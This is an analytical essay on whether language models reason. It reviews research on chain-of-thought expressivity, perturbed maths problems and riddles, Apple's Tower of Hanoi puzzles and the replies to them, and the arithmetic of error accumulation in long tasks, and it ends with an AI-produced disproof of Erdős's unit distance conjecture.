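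In their hypothetical example, a user asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The chatbot suggests a weak battery or thick oil, and adds that "based on your description" the battery is most likely. The user hasn't given a description, so the phrase looks like a pattern learned from other conversations. Because the exchange is hypothetical, it illustrates their claim but isn't evidence for it.

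The randomness in a model's output doesn't support their conclusion either, because it enters only when the software picks a token. As Floridi and colleagues mention, the software can always take the most probable token, which removes the randomness without changing the network. If the network compares explanations at all, it does so while computing the probabilities, and calling the process stochastic doesn't explain what happens during that computation.

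They also consider the objection that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. They answer that a model may have seen many similar problems and be matching new ones to them, like the student with the textbook. To explain GPT-4's results on Raven's matrices, a test of visual analogies, they suggest that its training text may have included descriptions of such puzzles. They conclude that "sporadic outperformance is not proof of genuine reasoning ability".

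They are right that a high score can have several causes, but they offer no evidence that the puzzles were in the training data. Familiarity is also a much weaker explanation for success on problems that nobody had solved, because there was no worked solution to match. Scott Aaronson's *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) describes a week in November when AI systems solved several such problems, including VP ≠ VNP, a central conjecture about the difficulty of computing certain polynomials. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the proof uses known techniques, including a rank argument and diagonalization, but human proofs also use known techniques.

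Floridi and colleagues make a better point about checking. They say that models generate hypotheses but need other systems to validate them. The VP ≠ VNP proof came with verification by the proof checker Lean, which is a good reason to trust it more than an unchecked answer. The verification doesn't explain how the model found the proof, because a checker only accepts or rejects what it receives.

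Skeptics argue that reasoning models don't differ fundamentally from earlier ones, because their chain of thought is still made of predicted tokens. The mechanism is the same, but the extra tokens change which problems a model can solve, and there are mathematical results on this.

### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Five cups of different colours stand in a row, and a list says which to swap, such as the first cup with the third, then the second with the fifth. A person can follow any list and know where every cup ends up by rearranging the row after each swap. The task seems to be inherently serial, meaning that nobody knows how to get the answer in a fixed number of rounds of work however long the list is, even with many helpers working in parallel.

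A transformer that answers immediately has only a fixed number of rounds, because the text passes through a fixed number of layers. A longer list adds tokens, which the transformer processes side by side, but no layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that one pass can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input's length and each gate can read any number of inputs. The cup task is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If NC¹ is larger than TC⁰, no transformer can solve the cup task in one pass for lists of every length, however it is trained.

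That condition is still unproved, though *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) describes it as a widely believed conjecture. The proof of VP ≠ VNP doesn't settle it because, according to Computational Complexity, that proof provides no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes.

Now let the model write down the new row after each swap. Each line depends only on the previous line and the next swap, which one pass can handle, and every token it writes adds another pass. Merrill and Sabharwal work out how much this helps when the input has n tokens:

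| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Slightly more at best, and nothing that needs more than logarithmic memory |
| Proportional to n | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cup task |
| Polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

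The proof of the last result uses each token to represent one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A transformer can't erase what it has written, so each token records a change to the machine's memory. Attention reads a memory cell by finding the latest change to it.

The upper limits apply to every transformer that fits their definitions, trained or untrained. The claims about gains are weaker, because they show only that some set of weights would produce those gains in a transformer with idealised attention and a slight change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may not find those weights.

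*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar task, in which a model has to name an object's final orientation after a series of rotations. There are 60 possible orientations, so guessing succeeds 1.7% of the time. Small transformers that learned to write down each intermediate orientation got every list right, up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models without written steps could keep track for about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four layers and 110 with eight.

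He and colleagues also gave the task in words to Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model with downloadable weights. With its full chain of thought, the model was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. Without the chain, it did little better than guessing. They consider this consistent with their theory, but the theory can hardly explain why the model failed on four rotations when a two-layer network managed eight. Without its chain, the model did equally badly on versions of the task that a single pass can in principle solve. Most likely it had never been trained to do such tasks in one pass. Even with the chain it was far from reliable, although a chain makes a perfect score possible in principle.

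These results refute the idea that a language model is limited to a fixed amount of computation per answer, but they don't show that any particular reasoning model uses the extra computation well. They require the answer to depend on the content of the chain of thought, which need not be an accurate or even readable account of how the model reached the answer. The results also have little bearing on the tenant's question. Applying a rule to a handful of dates takes few steps, so if the model gets it wrong, a lack of computation is probably not the cause. A chatbot that can run code could also solve the cups problem with a ten-line program.

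These limits matter when one model checks another. He and colleagues point out that a model grading a solution in one pass can check it if each step follows simply from a few earlier ones. If the solution gives only the final answer to a serial problem, the grader would have to solve the problem in one pass.

### What the design can settle in advance

People can know some things about a model before testing it, such as the limits on what it can compute in one pass, if the conjecture holds. Anyone who accepts Boghossian's account can also rule out machine reasoning without a test, but only because of how it defines reasoning. More usefully for the tenant, a model without a search tool can't have learned about a change in the law that came after its training data.

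A network's design doesn't show which procedures it has learned. Millière and Buckner say that nobody can reliably predict all of a model's capabilities before training, though people can often trace them to the training data afterwards. GPT-3 in 2020 and the reasoning models of 2026 both produce text one token at a time, yet they differ enormously in what they get right, so an argument based only on what they share can't explain the difference. Floridi and colleagues go beyond the design when they say that a model may fail once a puzzle has an unfamiliar twist. This is a prediction about behaviour, and anyone can test it by adding the twist.

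## Tests that change a familiar problem slightly

Researchers have tested Floridi and colleagues' prediction many times by making a small change to a problem that models usually solve and checking whether they still answer correctly. Some tests change only the names or numbers, and a model with a general procedure should still solve these. Others keep the familiar wording but change an important detail, and a model that relies on resemblance to its training text may then give the answer to the original problem.

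### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known test of this type, GSM-Symbolic. They turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of grade-school maths questions, into templates. *LPDS* (2026) describes the templates as fixing the steps of the solution but leaving names, numbers and other details open, so one problem can yield many versions. Models tended to score lower on the new versions than on the originals.

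The Apple team also added clauses that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of the last day's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five. Adding one such clause cut accuracy by up to 65%. The team concluded that models copy reasoning steps from their training data and can't reason logically.

Later work has weakened both the result and the conclusion. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models and found a statistically significant effect of the new versions in only eight. The new problems also tended to contain larger numbers, which make arithmetic errors more likely even when a problem is familiar. This explained some or all of the decline in several models. Among the models whose decline held up, some were weak at arithmetic, others lost track of which number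 belonged to what, and only two seemed to rely purely on patterns from their training data.

Distracting clauses also do less damage than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, collapsed when the researchers added distracting context. The stronger models also mostly coped with changes in format and wording.

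### Riddles with the trick taken out

In an old riddle, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, spends three days there and leaves on Friday, and the listener has to explain how. The traditional answer is that Friday is his horse. If the riddle is changed so that he leaves on Monday, the answer no longer needs a trick, because Monday is three days after Friday. But someone who recognises the riddle and stops reading, instead of counting the days, may still say that Friday is his horse.

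For *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) built 30 pairs of riddles at Princeton. They collected riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that the literal answer would be correct. In one riddle, three doors lead to a fire, an assassin, and a lion that hasn't eaten in three years. The lion's door is safest because the lion must have starved. In the altered version, the first room is empty and the lion hasn't eaten for only three days, so the first door is safest, and anyone who chooses the lion's door is giving the answer to the original riddle.

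Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each of the 60 questions ten times and gave a one-sentence explanation each time. A hundred adults each answered six questions on paper, three from each set, with no time limit.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles |
|---|---|---|
| Nine models, on average | 84.9% correct | 50.7% correct |
| People | 50.5% correct | 80.5% correct |

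All nine models did worse on the altered riddles, and 90.8% of their mistakes on these came from treating the question as a trick. By contrast, 57.6% of people's mistakes on real riddles came from taking the question literally. These classifications depend on the explanations that the models and people gave, and a model's explanation may not show how it reached its answer.

The researchers had planned to accept one answer per riddle, but they found that some riddles had other valid solutions and accepted those too. Under the original rule, people solved only 36.7% of the real riddles, but the pattern of results was the same.

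Fascendini and colleagues also tested whether the models remembered the riddles. They gave each model the first 40% of a real riddle and told it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each nearly reproduced the exact text for 43% of the riddles, while Qwen3.5 did so for 3%. The models that remembered more riddles also solved more of them. For each standard deviation increase in how closely a model reproduced a riddle, its odds of solving that riddle rose by 43%, and its odds of solving the altered version fell by 24%. This is the study's best evidence for pattern matching, because a general ability to solve riddles wouldn't have opposite effects on the two versions.

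It also makes scores on the real riddles a poor way to compare models with people. The researchers discarded answers from participants who already knew a riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles they could recite, so people mostly had to work out answers that some of the models could remember. The altered riddles are a fairer comparison, and the models' scores on them varied widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 86% right, more than the people did, while Claude Opus 4.6 got 35%. These two models recited the same number of original riddles, so remembering a riddle doesn't force a model to give the original answer to the altered version. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that current models lack the flexibility to choose a strategy that suits the problem, but this is hard to reconcile with Gemini's score.

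A more important limitation is that they ran none of the models in extended-reasoning mode. For Qwen3.5 they switched the mode off because its answers took too long. The results show what models do when they answer more or less immediately. If a model first wrote out "Friday plus three days is Monday", it might not give the answer about the horse. The experiment can't show how often this would help.

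The altered questions are also odd to ask. Nobody normally asks how a cowboy could arrive on Friday, stay three days and leave on Monday, so a listener might assume the speaker had misremembered the riddle and answer the original version. Fascendini and colleagues consider a similar objection, that it makes sense to expect a trick because nearly all questions worded like riddles have one. They reply that the models still failed to check whether this question needed a trick answer.

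Their reply matters more to the tenant than the objection does. Suppose she rents a room in her landlord's home, and the usual deposit rules don't cover lodgers. Her question looks like thousands of others except for one fact that changes the answer. If the chatbot answers the usual question, it will clearly state a rule that doesn't apply to her, and it won't help her that most people who ask about deposits aren't lodgers.

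### Taking away the right answer

Multiple-choice exams allow an even simpler change. Suppose a question asks which planet is closest to the Sun and offers Venus, Mercury, Mars and Earth. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the correct option in such questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. "Mercury" is no longer on the list, so a model that has learned to connect the question with that word has to rule out the other three planets.

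Across 16 models, accuracy fell by between 10% and 93%. Several large and widely used models did worse than random guessing, so something about the wrong options must have led the models to choose them. A model's size didn't reliably predict how much its accuracy fell, but recent models trained specifically for reasoning had much smaller drops.

The researchers also compared a public set of exam questions, which models may have seen in training, with a private one. Models did slightly better on the private questions, so memorised exam answers can't explain their original scores in general. But their public scores fell more than their private scores when the right option was removed, which suggests that memory had helped with some of the public questions. Professional translation between English and Spanish made little difference to accuracy or robustness, and affected scores less than removing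 the right option did.

Part of the drop probably has nothing to do with reasoning. A student who is fairly sure the answer is Mercury can recognize it in a list, but to choose "none" she has to be confident that three other options are wrong, so anyone with patchy knowledge would lose marks. A fall of 93%, or a score below chance, is harder to explain this way.

Outsiders rarely know exactly what was in a commercial model's training data. Chengshuai Zhao and colleagues at Arizona State University avoided this problem in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) by training small models from scratch. Their training text showed simple operations on strings of letters, such as moving every letter 13 places along the alphabet, with the intermediate steps written out. The models handled new examples that resembled the training text but failed when a test combined the operations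 in an unfamiliar way or used strings of a different length. Even when they failed, they often wrote fluent steps. A little more training on the new type of problem largely fixed the failure.

The experiment shows that a system can write orderly reasoning steps without having a general procedure for the task. But it is weak evidence about large models like ChatGPT or Claude, which are trained on a much wider variety of problems. A small model trained only on a narrow set of letter puzzles can do well on them without learning anything more general.

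### Easy questions that models must get right every time

The models in these experiments are months or years old, and some of the gaps have since closed. SimpleBench has more than 200 questions about everyday situations, including trick questions. Nine people averaged 83.7% on it. A statement on its website that people outperformed every tested model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, is now crossed out.

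Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026) therefore looked for a different weakness in *Humanity's First Exam*, measuring whether models answer easy questions correctly every time. They wrote 544 questions, in 136 groups of four closely related versions. One question, about a photograph of coffee mugs, is how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them.

The five best of 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. These models evidently had the ability, because they could solve a task from every family when given four tries. Across all 18 models, the gap between what a model could solve in four tries and what it solved reliably ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

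Some of the fall is arithmetic. If a model is right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting four answers in a row right and a 61% chance of getting sixteen. The lower score therefore needn't reveal a new defect, but it does show how a small error rate affects someone who needs every answer to be right. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, notes that small errors can add up in tasks with many steps. At 97% per step, a task with 23 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake, unless something catches it along the way.

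Each family began with a question that at least one of five models had answered wrongly in at least one of four attempts. The reviewers also had to find it absurd that a leading model could fail it. The exam left out questions that every model always got right, so the 2% to 4% of wrong answers isn't an error rate for easy questions in general.

Most of the remaining failures aren't obviously failures of reasoning either. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. According to Rojas, 31% involved misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, and 23% miscounting objects. If a model counts five mugs without steam when there are four, it may follow the question perfectly and still give the wrong answer. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

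### People make similar mistakes

None of this shows how people do when the details of a simple problem change. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short stories about everyday events and asked them to fill a gap with one of two options. In one story, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the reader has to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The coffee gets colder because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people answered correctly. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% did.

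People averaged 71% across the full set of stories, and the stories that were hard for them tended to be hard for the models too. Both did better, for instance, when Ali turned around with Chicago to his north than with a painting to his north, although turning around doesn't change what is north of him. Gemma 4 12B, a fairly small Google model, matched human answers best. Across the types of story, its performance had a correlation of 0.89 with people's accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect match. Simple measures of how common the words were didn't explain the resemblance.

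Carelessness doesn't explain it either. Studdiford and Lupyan retested a second group later in the session on questions they had got wrong. People were much more likely to fail these than questions they had got right, and some wrote justifications for their wrong answers. But the stories make some of these mistakes easy to make. A storyteller who mentions a stove usually has a reason, so a reader may assume that the stew ends up on it. This resembles the objection about the cowboy, and anyone who accepts it for people should also accept it for models.

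Studdiford and Lupyan then examined the models' attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They ran a model on a story about a painting north of Ali, then replaced the output of one head with what that head had produced for a mountain north of Ali. The right answer is the same for both, so if the replacement changed the model's preference, that head was sensitive to content. They did the same with a painting south of Ali, which changes the right answer, to find heads sensitive to the abstract relation.

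The models had both types of head. When the researchers switched off the most content-sensitive heads, the models' answers quickly stopped resembling people's. Switching off the heads sensitive to the relation affected the resemblance less than switching off heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models whose heads they examined. Switching off the content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more, so the sensitivity to content that causes a model's mistake about stew evidently helps it with other stories.

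The paper's explanation is that everyday problems usually depend on their details. When someone knocks over an object, the result depends on what the object is and what is in it, so a reasoner who ignored such details would often be wrong. When people need to ignore a problem's content, as in long multiplication, they generally learn a method and use pen and paper.

### Does brittleness rule out reasoning?

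Many sceptics argue that reasoning depends on a problem's structure, so a system that fails when only the names or wording change can't be reasoning. The Apple team drew this conclusion from GSM-Symbolic, and several of its members later used long puzzles to make a related case in *The Illusion of Thinking*. If the argument is sound, Studdiford and Lupyan's participants weren't reasoning either, since nearly all of them failed when coffee was replaced with stew.

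A sceptic can reply that people have the competence but fail to use it, and in some cases this is clearly right. In earlier work that Studdiford and Lupyan cite, people who could state how to tell odd numbers from even ones often mistook 798 for an odd number. They knew the rule, but the first two digits, which are odd, presumably interfered. A sceptic who accepts this explanation for people's errors should also accept it for a model's errors whenever someone can identify what interfered and show that the model succeeds without it.

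The riddle study identifies a plausible source of interference, the memory of the original riddle, but it doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 would have solved the altered versions if it had never seen the originals. An obvious next test would be to run the same questions in extended-reasoning mode. If the errors disappeared, the model had the competence and answered too soon. The case that it lacked the competence would be much stronger if it still made the errors after writing out the days of the week. The smaller drops among reasoning-trained models in Sánchez Salido and colleagues' test suggest that some failures would disappear, though those models may differ from the others in more than their reasoning training.

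Studdiford and Lupyan think people's mistakes are too consistent to be slips, and that people and models both handle everyday causes and effects mainly by matching patterns. On their view, we should expect ordinary reasoning to be brittle. Anyone who accepts Buckner's minimal account of inference could agree, but someone who thinks reasoning requires a general procedure would have to say that people reason less often than they suppose.

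The comparison with people has limits. Models learn from text that people wrote, so they could pick up human answers, including wrong ones, without using the same process to reach them. Studdiford and Lupyan switched off parts of the models, which they couldn't do with human participants, so their evidence about the mechanism in people is indirect. The resemblance was also weaker in the more capable models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human average, because they avoided mistakes that people often make. The researchers couldn't examine how those two models reached their answers. They suspect that the models' patterns suit the tasks better rather than being more abstract, but a more general procedure would also explain the scores.

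Brittleness on a task is evidence against a general procedure for that task, though the evidence is weaker if something else could have interfered. It doesn't show that a system never reasons. Someone deciding what to check needs to know where the errors fall more than what causes them. A model's score on standard questions can overstate how well it handles a case with one unusual feature, so the tenant should first check whether the answer accounts for her being a lodger. She has some advantage here, since people in the riddle study were better than most of the models at answering an altered question as written.

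## Long puzzles and open mathematical problems

A problem can also become longer without otherwise changing. The same method moves three disks or ten in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, so a model with a general procedure should solve both unless something else interferes. Sceptics cite a 2025 report by Apple researchers that reasoning models failed completely once such puzzles passed a certain size. Enthusiasts point to an OpenAI model that, less than a year later, disproved a conjecture that had stood for nearly 80 years.

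### Apple's four puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers swap sides along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers preferred puzzles to published maths exams because models may have seen the exams in training, and because they could adjust a puzzle's size and check every move with a simulator.

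The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size. They compared reasoning models with similar models that answered without a long chain of thought, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off. On small puzzles, the models without a long chain of thought did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

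The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, but near the size where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write shorter ones, although they mostly had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also put the solution method for two of the puzzles in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it, and accuracy still collapsed at about the same size. The researchers concluded that the models hadn't developed general problem-solving abilities and had trouble carrying out exact steps.

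The failures came at odd points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve. It solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time, yet went wrong after about four moves of an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. The researchers suggest that River Crossing examples are less common on the web. That would point to pattern matching, but River Crossing also lacks a simple rule for choosing the next move, which could explain the early errors too.

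### Objections, answers and replications

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days. Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing. He pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, but Apple had included such puzzles and marked the models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues then revised their paper to limit River Crossing to fewer than six pairs. They added that the models mostly failed even on solvable puzzles, starting at three pairs.

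Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room. A list of moves needs about ten tokens per move, so a limit of 64,000 tokens allows 12 or 13 disks at most. Apple dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks, but the token limit can't explain a collapse at eight or nine, since eight disks take 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen answers that the models stopped before reaching the limit, and he cites an output that broke off with a remark about not making the list too long. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came long before the end, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks.

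Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and nearly all the programs worked. He ran too few trials to measure the success rate. The programs show that the models could state the method, but this is a standard programming exercise that they had probably seen, so the programs don't show that the models could work it out. Shojaee and colleagues give this as a reason for not allowing tools. They compare the models to a student who has to integrate by hand in an exam, even though software could do it, so that the teacher can find out what the student understands. Not allowing tools makes sense when testing the network, but someone who just needs the puzzle solved should let the model write the program.

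Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the output caused the failures. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. But it solved River Crossing with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, and had most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The 100-pair puzzle is easier than its size suggests, because one pair can ferry all the others across, one pair at a time, by repeating the same two crossings. With five pairs and a boat for three, there are very few solutions and no such routine.

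Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, gave models a tool that moved one disk at a time, kept track of the position and blocked illegal moves. The models failed on smaller puzzles than they did when writing out the whole solution at once, often because they got stuck in loops. The researchers ran each test only once, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that losing track of the disks wasn't the whole problem either.

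*Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) offers a better explanation for the shrinking chains of thought. It separates failures in which a model declared the Tower of Hanoi too long for its token limit from those in which it tried and made a mistake. All the puzzles were well within the limits. Giving up accounted for 73.4% of failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.3% for DeepSeek-R1, the two main reasoning models in Apple's study, but only 10.7% for the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5. Further training one model on solutions without such statements more than halved the problem.

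Lawsen was therefore largely right about how the models in Apple's study failed. But a model that gives up might not have been able to finish, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely gave up, still made real mistakes on the larger puzzles.

Bubeck, of OpenAI, called Apple's results "wrong" in his interview with Quanta Magazine. He blamed a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and said "modern models starting with GPT-5.5 do not suffer from this issue". Nobody seems to have published a test of GPT-5.5 or any later model on Apple's puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but it covers models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and others of that period.

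Some indirect evidence supports Bubeck's statement. In *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026), GPT-5.5 received sketches of the solutions to 57 maths problems and completed 162 of 171 attempts within its first allotment of reasoning. It evidently rarely fails to carry out a mathematical plan. But longer tasks remain difficult even for newer models. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 37 of 77 long computer tasks, including 24 of the 30 that involved reconstructing software but only 13 of the other 47. These tasks require planning as well as execution, so they don't test his statement directly.

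### The arithmetic of long tasks

Suppose a model makes each move correctly with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the solution. It then solves an n-move puzzle with probability pⁿ.

| Accuracy per move | 5 disks (31 moves) | 8 disks (255 moves) | 10 disks (1,023 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 8% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 77% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 97% | 90% |

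A model that is right 99% of the time would look competent with five disks and hopeless with ten, although nothing about its ability had changed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to find the longest task that a model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

H, the number of moves a model has an even chance of completing without error, is about 69 at 99% accuracy per move, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. An improvement that is barely noticeable on a short test can therefore let a model complete tasks ten times as long.

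A constant error rate doesn't fit Apple's results, though. If half the attempts at eight disks had gone wrong by move 40, the accuracy per move would be about 98.3%, and a model that accurate would solve the five-disk puzzle only 58% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. Errors must become more frequent in larger puzzles, or cluster at certain points.

Sinha and colleagues found one way that errors depend on each other. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and then named one word per turn. The model had to look up the number and add it to a running total, which required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best in this test, Qwen3-32B answering without a chain of thought, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error.

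The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model got turn 100 wrong. With a correct record, the largest models almost always got that turn right, so the length of the conversation wasn't their main problem. One explanation is that a network trained to continue a text plausibly will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

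Reasoning versions of Qwen3 didn't show this effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, so it may not explain why the reasoning models in Apple's study collapsed. But the reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested started a fresh chain of thought each turn, whereas a model that writes hundreds of moves in one answer still has its earlier mistakes in its context.

GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. Claude 4 Sonnet could do the same with 432 numbers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 120. If its errors were independent, GPT-5 would get about 99.99% of steps right. Addition is easier than the Tower of Hanoi in one respect, because the numbers can be added in any order.

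Errors can also cluster on particular steps. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles and requested each move separately, with no record of earlier moves. OpenAI's o4-mini had a low error rate at every step of the Tower of Hanoi. In Checker Jumping, most steps had almost no errors, but a few went wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2, at low reasoning effort, had such steps once there were 15 checkers of each colour.

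Taking a majority vote over repeated attempts doesn't help with these steps, because the same wrong move keeps getting the most votes. The difficult steps varied from model to model, so a second model might catch some of the errors. Having the model write out several future moves before choosing the next one helped.

The tenant could run into this kind of failure if she pasted in six years of weekly rent payments and asked for the total. If a model working without a calculator added each of the 312 payments with 99.9% accuracy, it would get the total right about 73% of the time. The errors would occur even though the model can add, and a few lines of code would prevent them.

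### An answer nobody had written down

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by choosing a different distance. A point well inside a large grid has four others at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 then puts all of those pairs one unit apart.

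With the best choice of distance, the number of pairs grows like n^(1 + C/log log n), where C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n increases, so the growth is only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better, and most experts agreed. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is much higher and grows like n^(4/3).

In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its unreleased models had disproved the conjecture. In its proof, the model constructs arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs for infinitely many values of n, where δ is a fixed positive number. A simplified version of the proof gives a δ of about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, and the mathematician Will Sawin raised this to 0.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026).

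The proof extends Erdős's idea. His grid points can be written as a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with numbers from larger systems, called number fields, whose whole numbers form a grid in many dimensions. Some of these systems contain a great many elements with length 1 in every coordinate. Adding one of them to a grid point gives a point that is still one unit away after projection onto a plane. The number of dimensions has to grow without the grid becoming too sparse, so the proof uses infinite class field towers, which number theorists have known about since the 1960s.

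OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model that it was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. OpenAI hadn't trained the model specifically for mathematics or built software to search for proof strategies. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and that people then improved the presentation with the help of another OpenAI system.

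Nine mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Thomas Bloom, checked the proof, simplified it and commented on it. Alon, who had often heard Erdős lecture on the problem, called the solution "an outstanding achievement". Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, "without any hesitation". Bloom, who runs a website that collects Erdős's problems, was impressed but less surprised once he saw that the proof generalised the original grid to build a counterexample. The mathematicians also found parts of the argument needlessly complicated. For example, the model had used many prime numbers where Sawin saw that one was enough.

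The model can't have recalled a solution that nobody had written down, but it is sometimes hard to establish that nobody had. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how two young enthusiasts posted an AI proof of another Erdős problem on Christmas morning in 2025 that they believed was new. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had resolved the problem himself in 1977. An overlooked solution is far less likely for the unit distance problem, because generations of specialists had studied it, mostly hoping to prove the opposite.

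The result doesn't rule out that the model recalled the components. Alon and colleagues trace several of the main ideas to earlier papers, including the class field towers and a counting argument that produces the elements of length 1. One success also doesn't show how often a model will succeed. When a Google DeepMind team ran its best agent on 353 open Erdős problems, it solved nine. People had also failed to solve most of these problems, so the 344 failures aren't a sign of poor reasoning, but anyone who hears only about the nine successes will overestimate how dependable the agent is.

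### Approximate retrieval

Kambhampati offers a hypothesis to explain both kinds of result. He thinks a model uses its chain of thought to retrieve pieces of the written solutions in its training text and combine them into a plausible answer that someone can verify. Maths and programming suit this process because training can reward correct answers. The model doesn't have to learn a general method, and should fail when a problem needs more steps than its training prepared it for. Kambhampati calls this limit the "inference horizon" and believes Apple's puzzles exposed it.

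Much of the unit distance proof fits his account. Bloom writes that to find it, a person would have had to spend a lot of time on the problem, try seriously to disprove something nearly everyone believed, trust that other number fields were worth exploring, and know class field theory well. Few people meet all these conditions, but a model trained on the mathematical literature has the knowledge and can spend its time on unpromising ideas. Gowers adds that trying many things and getting lucky could produce a counterexample without deep insight, though he doesn't claim this happened here.

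Kambhampati's account does not easily explain how the model fitted the pieces together. For instance, the earlier paper behind the counting argument needed only one suitable element, while this proof needed many, and the number required grows rapidly with the dimension. The model had to adapt the argument and then make sure that the towers supplied number fields in which the adapted argument worked. No earlier text showed how to do this for the unit distance problem. If retrieval includes choosing ideas from distant fields, changing them and combining them into a valid proof, it includes much of what mathematicians mean by reasoning.

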